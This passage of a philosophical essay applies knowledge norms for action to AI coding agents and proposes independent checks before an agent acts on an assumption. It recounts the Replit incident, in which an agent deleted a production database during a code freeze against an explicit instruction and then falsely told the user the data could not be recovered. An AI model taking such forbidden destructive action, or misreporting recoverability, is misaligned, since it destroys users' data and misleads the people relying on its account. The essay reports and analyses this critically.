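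The deletion broke an explicit instruction, so it would have been wrong no matter what the agent knew. The knowledge norm is more relevant to what the agent told Lemkin about the rollback. This is the backup example in reverse, since the data could be recovered and the agent treated it as settled that it couldn't. If Lemkin had relied on what it said, he would have given up on recoverable data.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company*, the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about why it deleted the database, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is correct.

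Fortune reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback systems and a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures limit the damage a false assumption can do, though they don't give the agent more knowledge. If they reduced the loss in the backup example from 1,000 to 10, deleting the folder without checking would have an expected value of 0.78. Checking would still be better, at 0.88, but skipping the check would be a much smaller mistake.

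One incident can't show how often agents act on unchecked assumptions, but the question-answering tests by Su and Cardie and by Jeripity Venkata provide some indirect evidence. An agent that rarely asks what an ambiguous request means might delete the wrong "old project", and one that readily accepts false statements might trust an outdated note that the files were safe. But an agent can also use tools to check its assumptions, so the tests don't measure how often it would make such mistakes.

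### Following the rule without knowing whether one knows

People can't always tell whether they know something, as Williamson argues, and a language model may be worse at telling. Hawthorne and Stanley deal with this by appealing to excuses, as defenders of the assertion norm do. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe breaks the norm. He has no excuse if he knew that he didn't know, but he may have one if he had every reason to think that he knew.

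An excuse doesn't recover a company's lost files, so a developer needs a procedure that the agent can follow even when it can't tell whether it knows. Weatherson's discussion of checking suggests that the procedure should include an independent check. In his example, Florian has weighed his coffee beans and wonders whether his scale still works. Reading the same scale again won't help, but using a second scale will, even if it is less accurate, because it could give a different result if the first one were broken. Asking a model a second time whether there is a backup is too much like reading the same scale again. Listing the files on the backup drive is a better check, and restoring one of them is better still.

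Following this procedure doesn't guarantee knowledge. The list of files might come from a page that stopped updating yesterday, in which case the agent could be right about the backup only by luck. The agent also can't check everything, because each check relies on further assumptions, such as that it is looking at the right drive. A sensible developer would require checks where the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the effort of checking, so applying even a rule about knowledge requires some estimate of both.

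### Relying on a premise without believing it

If knowledge requires belief and AI agents have no beliefs, then they know nothing. Under the necessity claim, they could then never properly treat anything as a reason for acting, however carefully they checked it. Hawthorne and Stanley might reply that the norm doesn't apply to such systems. They accept that we can predict what many artefacts will do by ascribing partial beliefs and desires to them, but deny that this entitles us to say the artefacts have reasons for acting.

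A developer can still use a version of the rule that mentions neither knowledge nor belief. For example, the developer could let an agent rely on "there is a backup" when deleting files only if the agent has run a check that would probably have failed without a backup. Engineers can test whether the agent follows this rule by removing the backup and checking whether it still deletes the files. The agent doesn't need to feel convinced of anything, but it needs more than stored information. The agent in the earlier example had stored last week's log, which wasn't enough to make deleting the folder safe.

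On Williamson's account of outright belief, an agent that regularly relied on such premises would come close to believing them. Someone who thinks belief also requires conviction would disagree, but could still accept the same rule for when the agent may delete the files.
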